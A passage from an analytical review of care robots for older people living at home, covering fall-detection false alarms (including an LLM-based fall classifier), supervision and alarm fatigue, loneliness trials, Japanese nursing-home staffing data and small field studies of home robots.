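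The numbers of falls are small, so one more missed fall would change some of these percentages substantially. There is even less evidence for people with dementia. According to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, researchers have validated most wearable detectors on healthy volunteers, with accuracies of 95% to 100%.

### One sentence in a prompt

Fall detectors that perform well in a laboratory can give many false alarms in a home. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, evaluated a system that their company, Senecta, is developing. They first built two conventional detectors from laboratory recordings of staged falls. The detectors caught 100% and 94% of laboratory falls by people whose recordings had not been used to build them. In an occupied bedroom, the same detectors gave 14 and 24 false alarms a day.

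The company's own system uses a heat camera and a microphone. When it detects a noise and movement together, or a large movement alone, it sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, to check whether someone fell. In 76 hours of ordinary life, the model reviewed 395 clips and raised no false alarms. But it recognised only four of nine falls that the developers staged in view of the camera, and none of 15 in which the person landed out of sight.

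Much of this came from one sentence in the model's instructions, which stated that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. The developers had written it for a camera placed low behind a bed, but the model applied it literally, even to people lying at the edge of the picture. Without that sentence, the model recognised all nine visible falls and 13 of the 15 hidden ones. It raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips, but it mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls.

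The model also failed to flag all 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor after a fall. It checked for the moment of falling, so if it missed that moment, it would not correct the mistake from later clips. A typical bedroom clip took 21 seconds to review, and for part of the study the service took minutes or failed to respond. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise that basic safety functions keep working in the home when the connection fails. A system that depends on a remote model cannot do this alone.

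The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the test covered only 76 hours in one room. The result is statistically compatible with up to 1.2 false alarms a day. The developers also staged the falls themselves, so the study does not directly show how the model would classify an older person's real fall.

### False alarms in a thousand homes

An invented example shows why even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a care agency monitors 1,000 homes that average 0.5 serious falls each a year, or 500 in total. The detector catches 95% of these falls, missing 25 a year, and gives one false alarm per home every ten days. The agency then receives about 1.3 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 78 is real.

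Suppose the robot asks the resident first. This removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly cancels 5% of the real ones, for example because someone who has hit her head says she is fine. About five false alarms a day remain, and one alarm in five is real. However, serious falls that nobody hears about rise from 25 to about 49 a year. The agency avoids roughly 1,460 false alarms for each additional fall it misses.

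The table replaces the assumed detector with measured rates. It keeps the assumptions about the robot's question, because none of these studies measured them.

| Detector | False alarms a day | Serious falls missed a year | False alarms a day if the robot asks first | Serious falls missed a year if the robot asks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 100 | 25 | 5 | 49 |
| Updated ceiling camera (Kamo and colleagues) | About 220 | 162 | 11 | 179 |
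| Worn sensor (*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*), worn day and night | About 1,180 | 100 | 59 | 120 |
| AI model with its original instructions (Junca and Junca) | 0 to 1,200 | 278 | 0 to 60 | 289 |

These figures are rough because serious falls may be easier to detect than minor ones, and the last row depends on nine staged falls. But missed falls are a bigger problem in the measured rows than in the assumed one, and asking the resident cannot reduce them.

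The example also assumes a frail group of residents. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* reports that about 30% of people over 65 living in the community fall each year, and that 5–10% of falls cause a fracture. At those rates, 1,000 such people would have perhaps 15 to 30 fractures a year, and some more if people fall repeatedly. A detector in each of their homes might give just as many false alarms for far fewer serious injuries.

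Involving caregivers only in emergencies can save staff time even when most alarms are false, provided each alarm takes little time to deal with. If a nurse can settle each false alarm with a three-minute call, 100 false alarms a day take five hours. If someone has to drive out for 40 minutes each time, they take 67 hours. Two half-hour visits a day to every home would take 1,000 hours, so the emergency-only design still uses much less labour. It is more doubtful whether people would keep answering the alarms carefully.

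### When the resident says she is fine

The robot's question may wrongly cancel more than the assumed 5% of true alarms. *Are wearable devices effective for preventing and detecting falls* cites a study in which up to four in five older adults who wore an alarm button did not use it when they fell. Meng and colleagues cite research suggesting that many people hold back because they do not want to burden others. A robot that calls for help when it gets no answer has an advantage over a button because it can help someone who is unconscious. But a woman who would not press a button for fear of bothering her daughter may also tell the robot that she is fine.

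This may get worse if residents tell the robot they are fine out of habit. In the example, each resident gets about 37 false alarms a year and has a serious fall every other year. By the time a resident falls, she may have told the robot dozens of times that nothing is wrong. A robot that accepts a spoken "okay" might also mistake one from the television for the resident's answer.

If a woman who has fallen understands her situation and prefers to get up by herself, cancelling the alarm is not an error by Sorell and Draper's standards. But the robot hears the same "okay" from her as from someone who is confused. A second question a few minutes later would help to distinguish the two cases and would take little effort.

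False alarms can also affect the person being monitored. In *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, ten of the 15 participants whose watches warned of an irregular heart rhythm did not have that rhythm on a medical monitor. False alerts were associated with lower ratings of physical well-being and less confidence in managing symptoms. Only ten people received false alerts, and a fall alarm is easier to disprove than a heart warning because a resident generally knows whether she has fallen.

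### Problems that do not set off an alarm

Software can raise an alarm only when it detects an event that differs from ordinary life, and a slow decline may never produce one. *Toward Dignity-Aware AI* (2025) argues that fall detection is therefore too narrow, and that systems should also monitor how people move, sleep, eat, wash and use the toilet. Changes in these routines can be early signs of frailty or cognitive decline.

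Tracking routines would catch some of what an emergency-only design misses, but the system would no longer be limited to emergencies. If each of the 1,000 homes produced one unexplained change a month, the agency would get about 33 reports a day, and asking "Are you okay?" would settle few of them. A woman who stays in bed until eleven may be depressed, have a cold or be reading a novel. Somebody has to talk to her to find out, preferably somebody who knows how she usually is.

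Abuse is even harder to detect. A nephew who takes money from his aunt makes no sudden movement that a sensor could pick up. If she is afraid of him, she may tell the robot she is "okay" because he is in the room. He may also be the contact the robot calls. A visiting care worker can miss abuse too, but she can speak to the woman alone and notice changes in her manner.

A fall alarm, however accurate, goes off only after a person has fallen. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of studies in hospitals and long-term care, found no clear evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Their main potential benefit is a shorter wait on the floor, which could matter a great deal at home. In a study of people over 90 that Junca and Junca describe, about 80% of those who fell could not get up without help after at least one fall, and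 three in ten lay on the floor for an hour or more.

### Whether supervisors catch the machine's errors

Supervisors can fail in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Alarm fatigue sets in when people hear so many false alarms that they respond more slowly or stop paying attention. Supervisors can also lose readiness after a long period with nothing to do, and may no longer know what the system is doing when they have to take over.

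Most of the evidence for these problems comes from other workplaces. Meng and colleagues cite a review of alarm fatigue among intensive-care nurses to support the claim that false alarms reduce trust and make people pay less attention to later alarms. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on automation in fields such as aviation and driving, which has generally found that people become less aware of what a system is doing as it does more by itself.

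It is uncertain how well these findings apply to home care. An intensive-care nurse can look at the patient within seconds, whereas a nurse at a telecare centre may have only a silhouette and a severity level. That could make her more dependent on the machine, but she may also have fewer competing alarms and more time for each. Still, if 77 of every 78 alarms she answers are false, she is unlikely to treat the next one as urgent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that care staff may disable a system that burdens them with unpredictable alerts, even if it works technically.

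How much a supervisor can correct depends on what she sees. A nurse who only answers alarms can dismiss false ones, but she cannot correct a missed fall because it triggers no alarm. To find missed falls, someone has to check homes that have sent no alarm. In the bedroom Junca and Junca studied, the system produced almost ten clips an hour, each no longer than 30 seconds, so watching all of them would take between one and two hours a day for a single home.

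The AI model's written explanations could make checking easier. When it reported a laboratory fall, the time it gave was almost always within a second of the real one, so a supervisor could go straight to the right moment. For 16 of the 20 staged bedroom falls it missed, its explanation described someone losing balance or collapsing but concluded that this did not count. A supervisor who read these explanations would probably have noticed the mistakes, but the verdicts alone would have given no reason to check.

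But a fluent explanation can mislead. The model described one staged backward fall in the laboratory as a controlled squat. A tired supervisor who read that without opening the clip would have little reason to doubt it. Automation bias seems most likely in such cases, though Junca and Junca did not test how people respond to the explanations. Researchers could test this directly by hiding known errors among a nurse's ordinary reports and counting how many she catches at the start and at the end of a shift.

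People can judge falls well under good conditions. The two researchers who watched Kamo and colleagues' recordings agreed on the main type of fall in 97% of cases. Staff who write reports after a fall have less information. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* describes a long-term care study in which incident reports and video agreed on why the person had lost balance only 45.5% of the time. A person in the loop may therefore add little without the footage, the time to watch it and a clear task.

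Routine human contact provides a backup that does not depend on the detector. If the sensors miss a fall by the 84-year-old woman at nine in the evening, the care worker will find her the next morning. That is a dangerously long wait, but without visits she might lie there until her daughter rang the following evening and got no answer. A short phone call every morning would provide some of the same protection for much less labour, even if nobody read the robot's log.

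### How much autonomy people want for each task

People want more control over a robot for some tasks than for others. Yang and colleagues asked 21 adults in the United States to imagine four versions of the same household robot. The first acted on its own. The second learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked alone. A hired operator remotely controlled the third, and the user remotely controlled the fourth. Participants rated how much control each version would give them, then ranked all four for several tasks.

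| Tasks | Preferred robot | Less popular choices |
|---|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the post | Autonomous or taught by the user | Both remote-controlled versions were most often last |
| Feeding the dog, playing a board game with an ill mother | Controlled by the user | Opinions differed on whether an operator or an autonomous robot came next |
| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medication after surgery | Controlled by the user | The autonomous robot came last |

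Participants rated their sense of control about as low with the robot that had a remote operator as with the fully autonomous one. They rated it much higher with the robot they could teach, although that robot also worked by itself. But Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicted that a user who trusted the operator would feel about as much control as with a robot she had taught.

This complicates the case for human supervision. An operator at a distant company may make the robot safer, but the resident may feel no more in charge than if a machine were deciding. A supervisor she knows, or settings she has chosen, might serve her better. Some participants did want a person to operate the robot during the board game, because they thought their mother would feel less lonely. They valued the operator as company for her, which is closer to the argument for human contact than to the argument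 for supervision.

All participants were between 18 and 34, and none of them used the robots in the study. For the board game, they imagined themselves as the absent son or daughter. The mother might not agree that her daughter's steering makes a robot feel like company, and she might object to being visible through its camera.

Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2022), whom Yang and colleagues also cite, studied a mobile robot that caregivers operate from a distance. Users preferred more autonomy for simple tasks and less for complex ones. Yang and colleagues think risk matters more than complexity, since sorting medicine bottles is simple but a mistake could be serious. Their results fit this view, but they did not directly compare the effects of risk and complexity.

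Giving users more control does not always make a robot more helpful. In another experiment they cite, a robot grasped objects better when it had more autonomy, but its users felt less in control. Some participants in their own study ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted that they could steer it well. An older person with shaky hands might have the same worry.

The conflict is clearest with medication. This is one of the tasks over which the younger participants most wanted to keep control, and the 84-year-old woman may well feel the same about her pills. But her memory loss makes mistakes likely. If she controls the robot, someone else needs to notice when she has taken the same dose twice. If her daughter controls it, the pills may be safer, but the woman loses a decision she has always made for herself.

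## Trials and staffing data on loneliness and human contact

A care robot could make an older woman less lonely while reducing her contact with other people. Loneliness is the feeling of having less company than one wants, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, which researchers can count. Trials of companion robots have measured loneliness far more often than contact with other people. The main data on whether robots replace people come from Japanese nursing homes and cover staff numbers, not visits or conversations.

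### Average effects on loneliness

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average. Because the studies use different questionnaires, it expresses the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants and found that loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations on average. That would be about six points on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80. The paper calls this robust evidence, but 11 of the 19 studies had no control group and only compared people's scores before and after they used a robot. People who join a study when they feel especially lonely often feel better a few weeks later even without a robot.

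The eight studies with control groups showed a larger effect, 0.88, which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take as a sign that rigorous studies capture the benefit better. This figure is very uncertain. Its published 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a reduction of 1.71 to an increase of 0.04, but the reported p-value implies that the whole range should be below zero. A missing minus sign would explain the mismatch. Four of the 20 results behind the figure come from one study of a robotic cat with 36 people in a Turkish hospital, where the effect was exceptionally large. That study is also the only evidence for Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's findings that robots work especially well in hospitals and in Turkey. Their finding that robots work better in Japan than in the United States depends on six nursing-home residents who had an AIBO robot dog.

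Effects were about 0.4 standard deviations smaller in people's own homes than in nursing homes. Only one of the eight controlled studies took place in private homes. It lasted six weeks and compared 32 South Koreans who used a robot called PIO with a control group of 33.

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. They argue that bad results may be naturally scarce because robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier. But their test compares effects in small and large studies, and the absence of harm would not explain why small studies show bigger benefits.

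In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots that converse without a human operator with people who have no cognitive impairment. Ten studies had usable loneliness scores, which improved by 0.35 on average. These were all before-and-after comparisons, because too few studies had usable control groups. Robots seemed to help more than devices without a body (0.48 against 0.27), but there were only four robot studies and their results varied considerably. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and it did not report the averages needed for pooling, so the results mostly describe older technology than people can buy today.

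*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the robot. Only three of these measured loneliness. The average reduction was 0.67, but the interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, and Gou and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a significant effect. Three small trials that disagree with one another could hardly have produced a clear answer, so this result doesn't show that robots fail to help. The evidence on depression was better, with a small improvement of 0.25 across seven trials.

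| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled for loneliness | Compared with | Average reduction in loneliness (95% interval) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, all studies | 19: 13 in institutions, 6 in private homes | Control groups or the same people beforehand | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.92) | 15 of 19 rated moderate to high, on a checklist without its items on blinding |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, controlled studies | 8: 7 in institutions, 1 in private homes | Control groups | 0.88 (about 0 to 1.71) | Results varied greatly between studies |
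| Satake and colleagues | 10, in private homes and institutions | The same people beforehand | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) | 1 of the 17 studies reviewed rated high |
| Gou and colleagues | 3, at least two of them in care facilities | Randomised control groups | 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57) | Low certainty |

Robots probably reduce loneliness somewhat for some people, at least for a few weeks. The size of the effect in private homes is much less certain. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with people of all ages, only two of which took place in a home or community setting. They did not pool results on loneliness. On depression and quality of life, the averages favoured robots but were compatible with no effect.

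### What the control groups received

The best-known early trials used PARO, the robotic seal. In a 2013 New Zealand trial with 40 residents of rest homes and a hospital, people who spent 12 weeks with PARO scored seven points lower for loneliness on the UCLA scale than the control group. Results like this made PARO the standard example of a robot that works.

Later trials tested whether the robotics mattered. An Australian trial with 415 care residents with dementia gave one group a plush toy, so that they also had something soft to hold and similar attention from staff. Agitation did not differ significantly between the residents with PARO and those with usual care. Everyone in these trials can see who has the robot, and a participant who knows that researchers expect her to feel less lonely may say that she does. Kim and Jeon point to comparisons like the one with the plush toy as a partial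 remedy.

A 2008 trial in American nursing homes compared the robot dog AIBO with a real dog. In *Effectiveness of Technology Interventions in Addressing Social Isolation, Connectedness, and Loneliness*, Balki, Hayes and Holland (2022) report that some studies found a pet robot as beneficial as animal-assisted therapy. This is about as close as the loneliness studies come to comparing a robot with a visit from a person. Kim and Jeon describe a trial that did compare a robot with a person, but the participants were 15 children with autism. Their eye contact improved about equally whether a robot or a therapist led the sessions.

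Many studies have no control group. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a review of all kinds of help for lonely people, describes four studies of robots, only one of which had a control group. That study used a robot parrot that hatched from an egg and grew up.

It also matters who runs the sessions. According to Kim and Jeon, the most consistent benefits for people with dementia came from 20- to 30-minute PARO sessions led by trained staff two or three times a week for at least ten weeks. In a Taiwanese trial with 118 participants, residents had group sessions with PARO once a week. If a resident feels less lonely afterwards, PARO, the staff member and the other residents may all have contributed. An Australian trial from 2020 avoided this problem by giving people with dementia half an hour alone with a companion robot five days a week, but it measured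 depression, not loneliness.

A staff-led session adds a robot to human contact, as supporters of human involvement recommend. Trials of such sessions provide little evidence about a woman who is alone with her robot for 23 hours a day. Kim and Jeon conclude that care robots should supplement human care rather than replace it, with someone there to run the sessions.

### A randomised trial in private homes

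*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial in private homes in and around Tokyo. All 73 participants were at least 65, lived alone, felt lonely, and were physically and mentally independent. Their average age was 82, and 94% of those who finished were women. The trial assigned 36 of them to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a humanoid robot that talks.

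Trained human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote BOCCO emo's conversational replies. When a woman told the robot about her day, it sent them the recording, and one of them wrote a sympathetic reply that the robot spoke aloud. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. The robot also delivered ready-made quizzes, greetings and reminders, and relatives could send messages through it from a phone. The control group received no service during the four weeks.

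Thirty-four people in each group completed the trial. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale with the robot and by 0.6 points without it, a difference of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9), or about 0.3 standard deviations. Well-being also improved a little more in the robot group. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial to detect a difference of seven points, as in the New Zealand PARO trial, so the effect was less than half of what they had considered meaningful. They suggest that Japanese people may be more reluctant to admit loneliness, or that robots may have a stronger effect in the more structured social life of a care facility.

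Since people wrote the replies, the trial did not test whether AI can keep someone company. Murayama and Takase expect similar results from robots that work without operators, because users of such robots describe similar experiences. But their participants said that the operators' replies made the conversations feel authentic, which is a reason to doubt that software would do as well. The trial also compared the robot only with no service. Sympathetic messages several times a day might have helped just as much by telephone, and a control group that received them that way would have shown what the robot added.

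Murayama and Takase also asked how often participants met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives. (They write in their limitations section that they did not collect data on frequency of contact, but they report it in their results.) Both groups had about 37 contacts a month before and after the trial. The estimated effect of the robot was 0.1 contacts a month, but the interval runs from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more, so a loss of nearly two contacts a week, or a fifth of the total, can't be ruled out.

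The study also could not show whether paid visits would decline. None of the participants had been certified for Japan's long-term care insurance, so they were unlikely to have regular care visits that a robot could replace. Four weeks is also a short time for a daughter to change how often she phones. Some participants described more contact with other people, at least when the robot gave them a reason for it. An 84-year-old woman introduced BOCCO emo to her friends, and it gave them something to talk about. An 89-year-old enjoyed talking with her daughter and grandchildren through it.

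### Trials of conversational AI

Fewer controlled studies have tested AI that converses on its own. One of the three trials in Gou and colleagues' loneliness analysis, published in 2025, tested a conversational voice system with 50 people in the United States, whose average age was 79. Participants used it twice a day, and also as needed, for 12 weeks. This was three times as long as the Tokyo trial, which gave the novelty more time to wear off.

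*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults who lived alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, depression and social isolation all improved in the robot group compared with the control group. In interviews, participants said the robot not only provided company but also helped them get back into a routine and feel more capable.

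The result for social isolation is notable because none of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed had used a validated measure of it. If the participants really saw more of other people, this would be evidence against the fear that robots reduce contact between people. But the study was small, and the review says only that participants were "allocated" to the groups, so the assignment may not have been random. The review also describes other robot studies that found no significant change in loneliness.

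### Robots and staff in Japanese nursing homes

Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that providers under cost pressure would use robots to cut staff hours. Economists have tested part of this prediction in Japan, which adopted care robots early because it has an aging population, too few care workers and little immigration.

Comparing nursing homes with and without robots could be misleading. A rich home may be able to afford both robots and extra staff, while another may buy robots because it can't find anyone to hire. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, therefore used regional differences in robot subsidies as what economists call an instrumental variable. A subsidy gives a home a reason to buy robots that is unrelated to its own wealth or staffing problems. If subsidies affect staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, the researchers can use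 these regional differences to estimate how robots affect staffing. The method would fail if, for example, the regions with generous robot subsidies also did more to help nursing homes recruit.

Eggleston and colleagues found that robots led care homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) again found more employment and fewer retention problems in an updated version of the paper. *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society*, a summary from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), reports that homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without them.

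*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) looked at changes over time and at which tasks the robots did. It used surveys from 2020 and 2022, according to *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*, an article in the trade publication I Advance Senior Care. Again, homes that adopted robots gained staff and kept them more easily. The link was strongest for monitoring robots and for care workers without regular contracts. As robots took over more of certain tasks, care workers put more effort into what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers.

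In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Lee and colleagues report that residents fell more often in homes with mobility robots, which help them with physical activities. They suggest that vulnerable residents may have difficulty when they use new technology to move around more.

These findings count against the prediction that robots will quickly lead to fewer staff. They also support the hope, which Sparrow and Sparrow called naive, that care workers will use the time they save for more personal care. But Japan may be a favourable case. A manager who can't fill her vacancies gains more from a robot that stops her staff from leaving than from one that replaces them. Subsidies also covered part of the price of a robot, so homes had less need to recover the money from wages. In a country with plenty of care workers and no subsidies, managers might decide differently.

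The number of staff is also only a rough guide to how much time residents spend with them. Suppose a home with 50 full-time workers replaces three of them with six half-time workers. It now has 6% more staff working the same total hours. Each resident would get more time with staff only if total hours rose faster than the number of residents.

### Why nursing-home results may not apply to private homes

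When a robot saves a care worker ten minutes in a nursing home, she is still in the building and may spend the time with another resident. In a private home, she can leave ten minutes earlier and drive to her next client. The agency then uses its staff more efficiently, but the first client loses ten minutes of company.

The difference between nursing homes and private homes is clearest in monitoring. With sensors, a night worker in a nursing home may no longer have to open every door to check that residents are in bed, and she can go straight to the person who needs her. In a private home, checking on the person may be the only reason for a visit, and a sensor would then make the visit unnecessary.

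The robots also differ in whether they need a worker present. APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* lists transfer aids among the main types in Japanese nursing homes. These help staff move residents, so a worker has to be there. Sensors and talking companions can work without one.

A home care agency could even hire more people while each client saw less of them. Suppose its 20 care workers each spend six hours a day with clients, which gives 120 clients an hour each. The agency then installs robots, cuts each client's time to half an hour and takes on another 120 clients. It hires one more care worker to cover emergencies, so its staff grows by 5%. An economist who counted employees would find that robots had created a job, although each original client had lost half an hour of company a day.

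Whether this would be bad overall depends on whether the 120 new clients had help before. If the staff shortage had left them with none, they now gain half an hour of human company, and the staffing argument for minimal involvement is strongest in this case. But the original clients get less human company as a result, and employment figures would not show that loss.

Staffing data also leave out relatives, who may visit less often once a robot is keeping watch.

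### Less loneliness with less company

Murayama and Takase describe loneliness as the result of a gap between the social contact people have and the contact they want. Loneliness can therefore fall either because people get more contact or because they want less.

Suppose the 84-year-old woman would like ten good conversations with people a week but has six. She gets a robot that talks well, and after a few months she wants only five. Her daughter notices that she sounds more cheerful and calls her one time fewer each week. The woman now has five conversations a week, which is as many as she wants, so her loneliness score improves. The robot would look like a complete success in a trial that measured only loneliness.

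In this example, nobody asked the woman whether she wanted this arrangement. The calls became less frequent because she sounded cheerful, and she may have adjusted to that because she had no alternative. Supporters of minimal involvement could reasonably defend the outcome because she is content, her daughter has a free evening, and nobody has forced anything on her. Sorell and Draper would have little reason to object if she had chosen the arrangement herself.

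The lost call also matters for practical reasons. Some of the evidence that Sharkey and Sharkey cite concerned a decline in social engagement, not only feelings of loneliness. If engagement itself protects health, a robot that relieves loneliness may leave part of the health risk in place. A daughter may also notice on the phone that her mother is muddled or has stopped mentioning a friend, neither of which the loneliness questionnaire would record.

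A robot might also put the woman in touch with her grandchildren more often without making her less lonely, for example because she misses her late husband. Researchers would need to measure loneliness and contact separately to detect either case.

### A trial that would separate the two effects

Researchers could compare four groups of older people who already receive home care to find out whether a robot helps by itself and whether it reduces the human company they have.

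| Group | Robot | Human contact | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | None | Continues as usual | Baseline |
| Robot with protected visits | Yes | The agency may not cut or shorten visits | Shows what the robot adds |
| Robot with flexible visits | Yes | The agency and family may change visits as they like | Shows whether contact falls, and what happens if it does |
| Extra company | None | Usual visits, plus extra visits or calls that cost as much as the robot | Shows what the same money buys in human time |

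The comparison between the two robot groups matters most. If visits become shorter only in the flexible group but loneliness falls equally in both groups, the robot has made up for the lost company, at least as measured by the questionnaire. If loneliness falls only in the protected group, the benefit depends on keeping the visits. The fourth group would test Sparrow and Sparrow's claim that society should consider paying for more human care before it settles for robots.

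An agency plans its rota for all its clients together, so the researchers should assign whole agencies, rather than individual clients, to the groups. They could take the length of visits from the agencies' records and the number of calls from phone bills, and use a short diary to record visits from friends and family. The robot would have to hold conversations without an operator. The trial should last at least a year, since families and agencies will not change their habits in a month. It should also include people with mild memory loss, whom the Tokyo trial left out.

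Such a trial would have to be much larger than those so far. Murayama and Takase calculated that they needed 36 people in each group to detect a seven-point difference in loneliness. By the same method, detecting the three-point difference they found would take about 180 per group. Contact with other people varies so much from month to month that detecting a loss of four contacts a month would take around 250 per group, before allowing for dropouts. Assigning whole agencies would increase these numbers, because clients of the same agency tend to have similar experiences.

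## What happened when robots were placed in homes

Evidence about daily life with a care robot comes mainly from small field studies, with some first-hand accounts from journalists. These cases have no comparison groups, so they can't show whether a robot made anyone less lonely or led anyone to visit less often. They are more useful for learning how people use a robot after the first day, what breaks, and who has to fix it.

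### More to talk about and fewer calls

*A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) describes the Guardian project, which placed a tabletop robot called Misty in homes in the Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland in late 2022. Most of the 90 participants took part in groups of three: an older person, a family caregiver and a care worker. Italian households kept the system for six weeks and the others for two. Dutch households divided the two weeks between Misty and Lizz, a character on a tablet screen. Nine of the Swiss participants discussed the robot in focus groups without ever living with it.

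Caregivers typed reminders and suggestions into an app, and the robot, Misty, spoke them aloud at least three times a day. Misty could not understand speech, so the older person answered on a tablet beside it, and the caregivers could read the answers. The researchers had switched off its wheels to reduce the risk of someone tripping over it.

Most participants found the reminders useful, but the timing did not always fit their schedules. One woman had to take her medicine at a time that depended on when she finished dinner, which the system could not detect. The most common complaint was that the robot, Misty, did not reply when spoken to, though one Dutch participant kept chatting to it.

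Some caregivers said the robot gave them more to talk about on visits, because it was a curiosity and they could ask about the answers on sleep and well-being. Two Swiss care workers feared that it would replace human contact. The same study partly supports this fear, since some care workers said they were glad they no longer needed to call or bother their clients every day. Their clients may have been glad too, but nobody counted the calls before and after. Most caregivers said they would rather phone and stay in direct contact. A robot could therefore improve the conversation on each visit while reducing the number of calls, and an interview that covered only one of these effects would miss the other.

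Human supervision was inconsistent. Care workers still had to verify that clients had followed the reminders, since a client could tap the tablet without taking the pill. Some older people doubted that care workers were using the system, and particularly appreciated relatives who did. If they were right, a client could report a bad night and wrongly assume that a professional had read the report. Care workers wanted the robot to offer to call a relative, nurse or doctor when someone felt unwell, instead of replying that it would be better tomorrow.

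Some older people were ashamed of having the robot because it showed that they needed care. Participants mentioned such feelings when the researchers came to install the robot, although Hofstede and colleagues suggest that they emerge only after prolonged use.

### Four people in Hong Kong

In *Exploring the Presence of Humanoid Social Robots at Home* (2022), Leung, Zhao and colleagues lent a 30 cm humanoid called Ka Ka to four older people for two weeks. Ka Ka responded to voice commands, played music, read out the news and weather, and gave reminders.

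- An 81-year-old woman lived alone, and her daughter visited every day. The daughter thought that even asking Ka Ka for the weather forecast gave her mother some stimulation.
- A 76-year-old woman lived alone while her husband was in a nursing home that restricted visits because of COVID-19. She said Ka Ka's reminders to eat made her feel warm, but her family caregiver thought there were too many technical problems for her to handle.
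- An 86-year-old woman lived alone in a retirement village, the only one of the four settings that was not an ordinary private home. She found Ka Ka hard to use because it had to be connected to a laptop.
- A 65-year-old man lived with his wife. He said Ka Ka had increased their conversations, and she called it a new topic for the family.

The robot recorded 506 interactions, or about nine per person per day. The researchers had encouraged everyone to use Ka Ka daily, which may partly explain the frequent use. Use rose in the last two days, perhaps because participants wanted to try things they would soon have to talk about in interviews. The wife in the fourth home thought the novelty would last a week at most. The records can't show whether she was right, because they cover only two weeks and come from people who had agreed to use the robot.

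The study accepted only people who lived with a family caregiver or had contact with one at least once a week, so all four had regular family contact. It shows that a robot can give relatives something to do together, but not how a robot would affect someone whose relatives don't visit.

### What caregivers write in advance

In the Netherlands, the Guardian researchers added personal details, such as news of a favourite sports team, to the messages delivered by the robot Misty. Many Dutch participants could later quote those messages with pleasure, while Italian and Swiss participants, whose messages lacked these details, did not recall theirs. The countries differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that part of what people enjoyed came from a person who had asked about their interests.

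In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise*, Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026) make this work part of the design of their system, Speaking Memories, which talks with people who have dementia about their past. Before a session, relatives and caregivers enter life stories, photographs and other personal details on a secure website. During the session, AI models base the robot's replies on that material, what the person says, and signs of emotion in their face and voice.

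The first deployment had problems with slow replies and turn-taking, so the researchers rebuilt the dialogue system and tested it again with people who had dementia. They report replies in under six seconds and positive feedback from participants and caregivers. Six seconds is still a long pause in a conversation, especially for someone who may lose track of the question. The project covered several dementia-care sites and tested conversation sessions, so we can learn little from it about living with a robot in a private home.

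"Caregiver-in-the-loop" is used here in the unusual sense that the caregiver supplies and manages the material but doesn't have to be present at each session, so she doesn't approve the robot's responses in real time. This would suit a daughter who lives 200 km away, since she could write down the names of her mother's friends in advance. But if the robot shows the mother a photograph of her late husband and she asks when he is coming home, the software can use only the information the daughter thought to provide. If the daughter were there, she might anticipate the question and change the subject.

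### A husband at home with Robbie

Brenda Marquis, who lives in New Hampshire, uses a robot to cover some of the time she would otherwise have to be present for her husband, Brian. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the couple's life with the robot, a Stretch 4 they call Robbie. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Brenda looks after him from a motorised wheelchair and could not find enough home care workers. Both are 59, younger than most people in studies of older adults.

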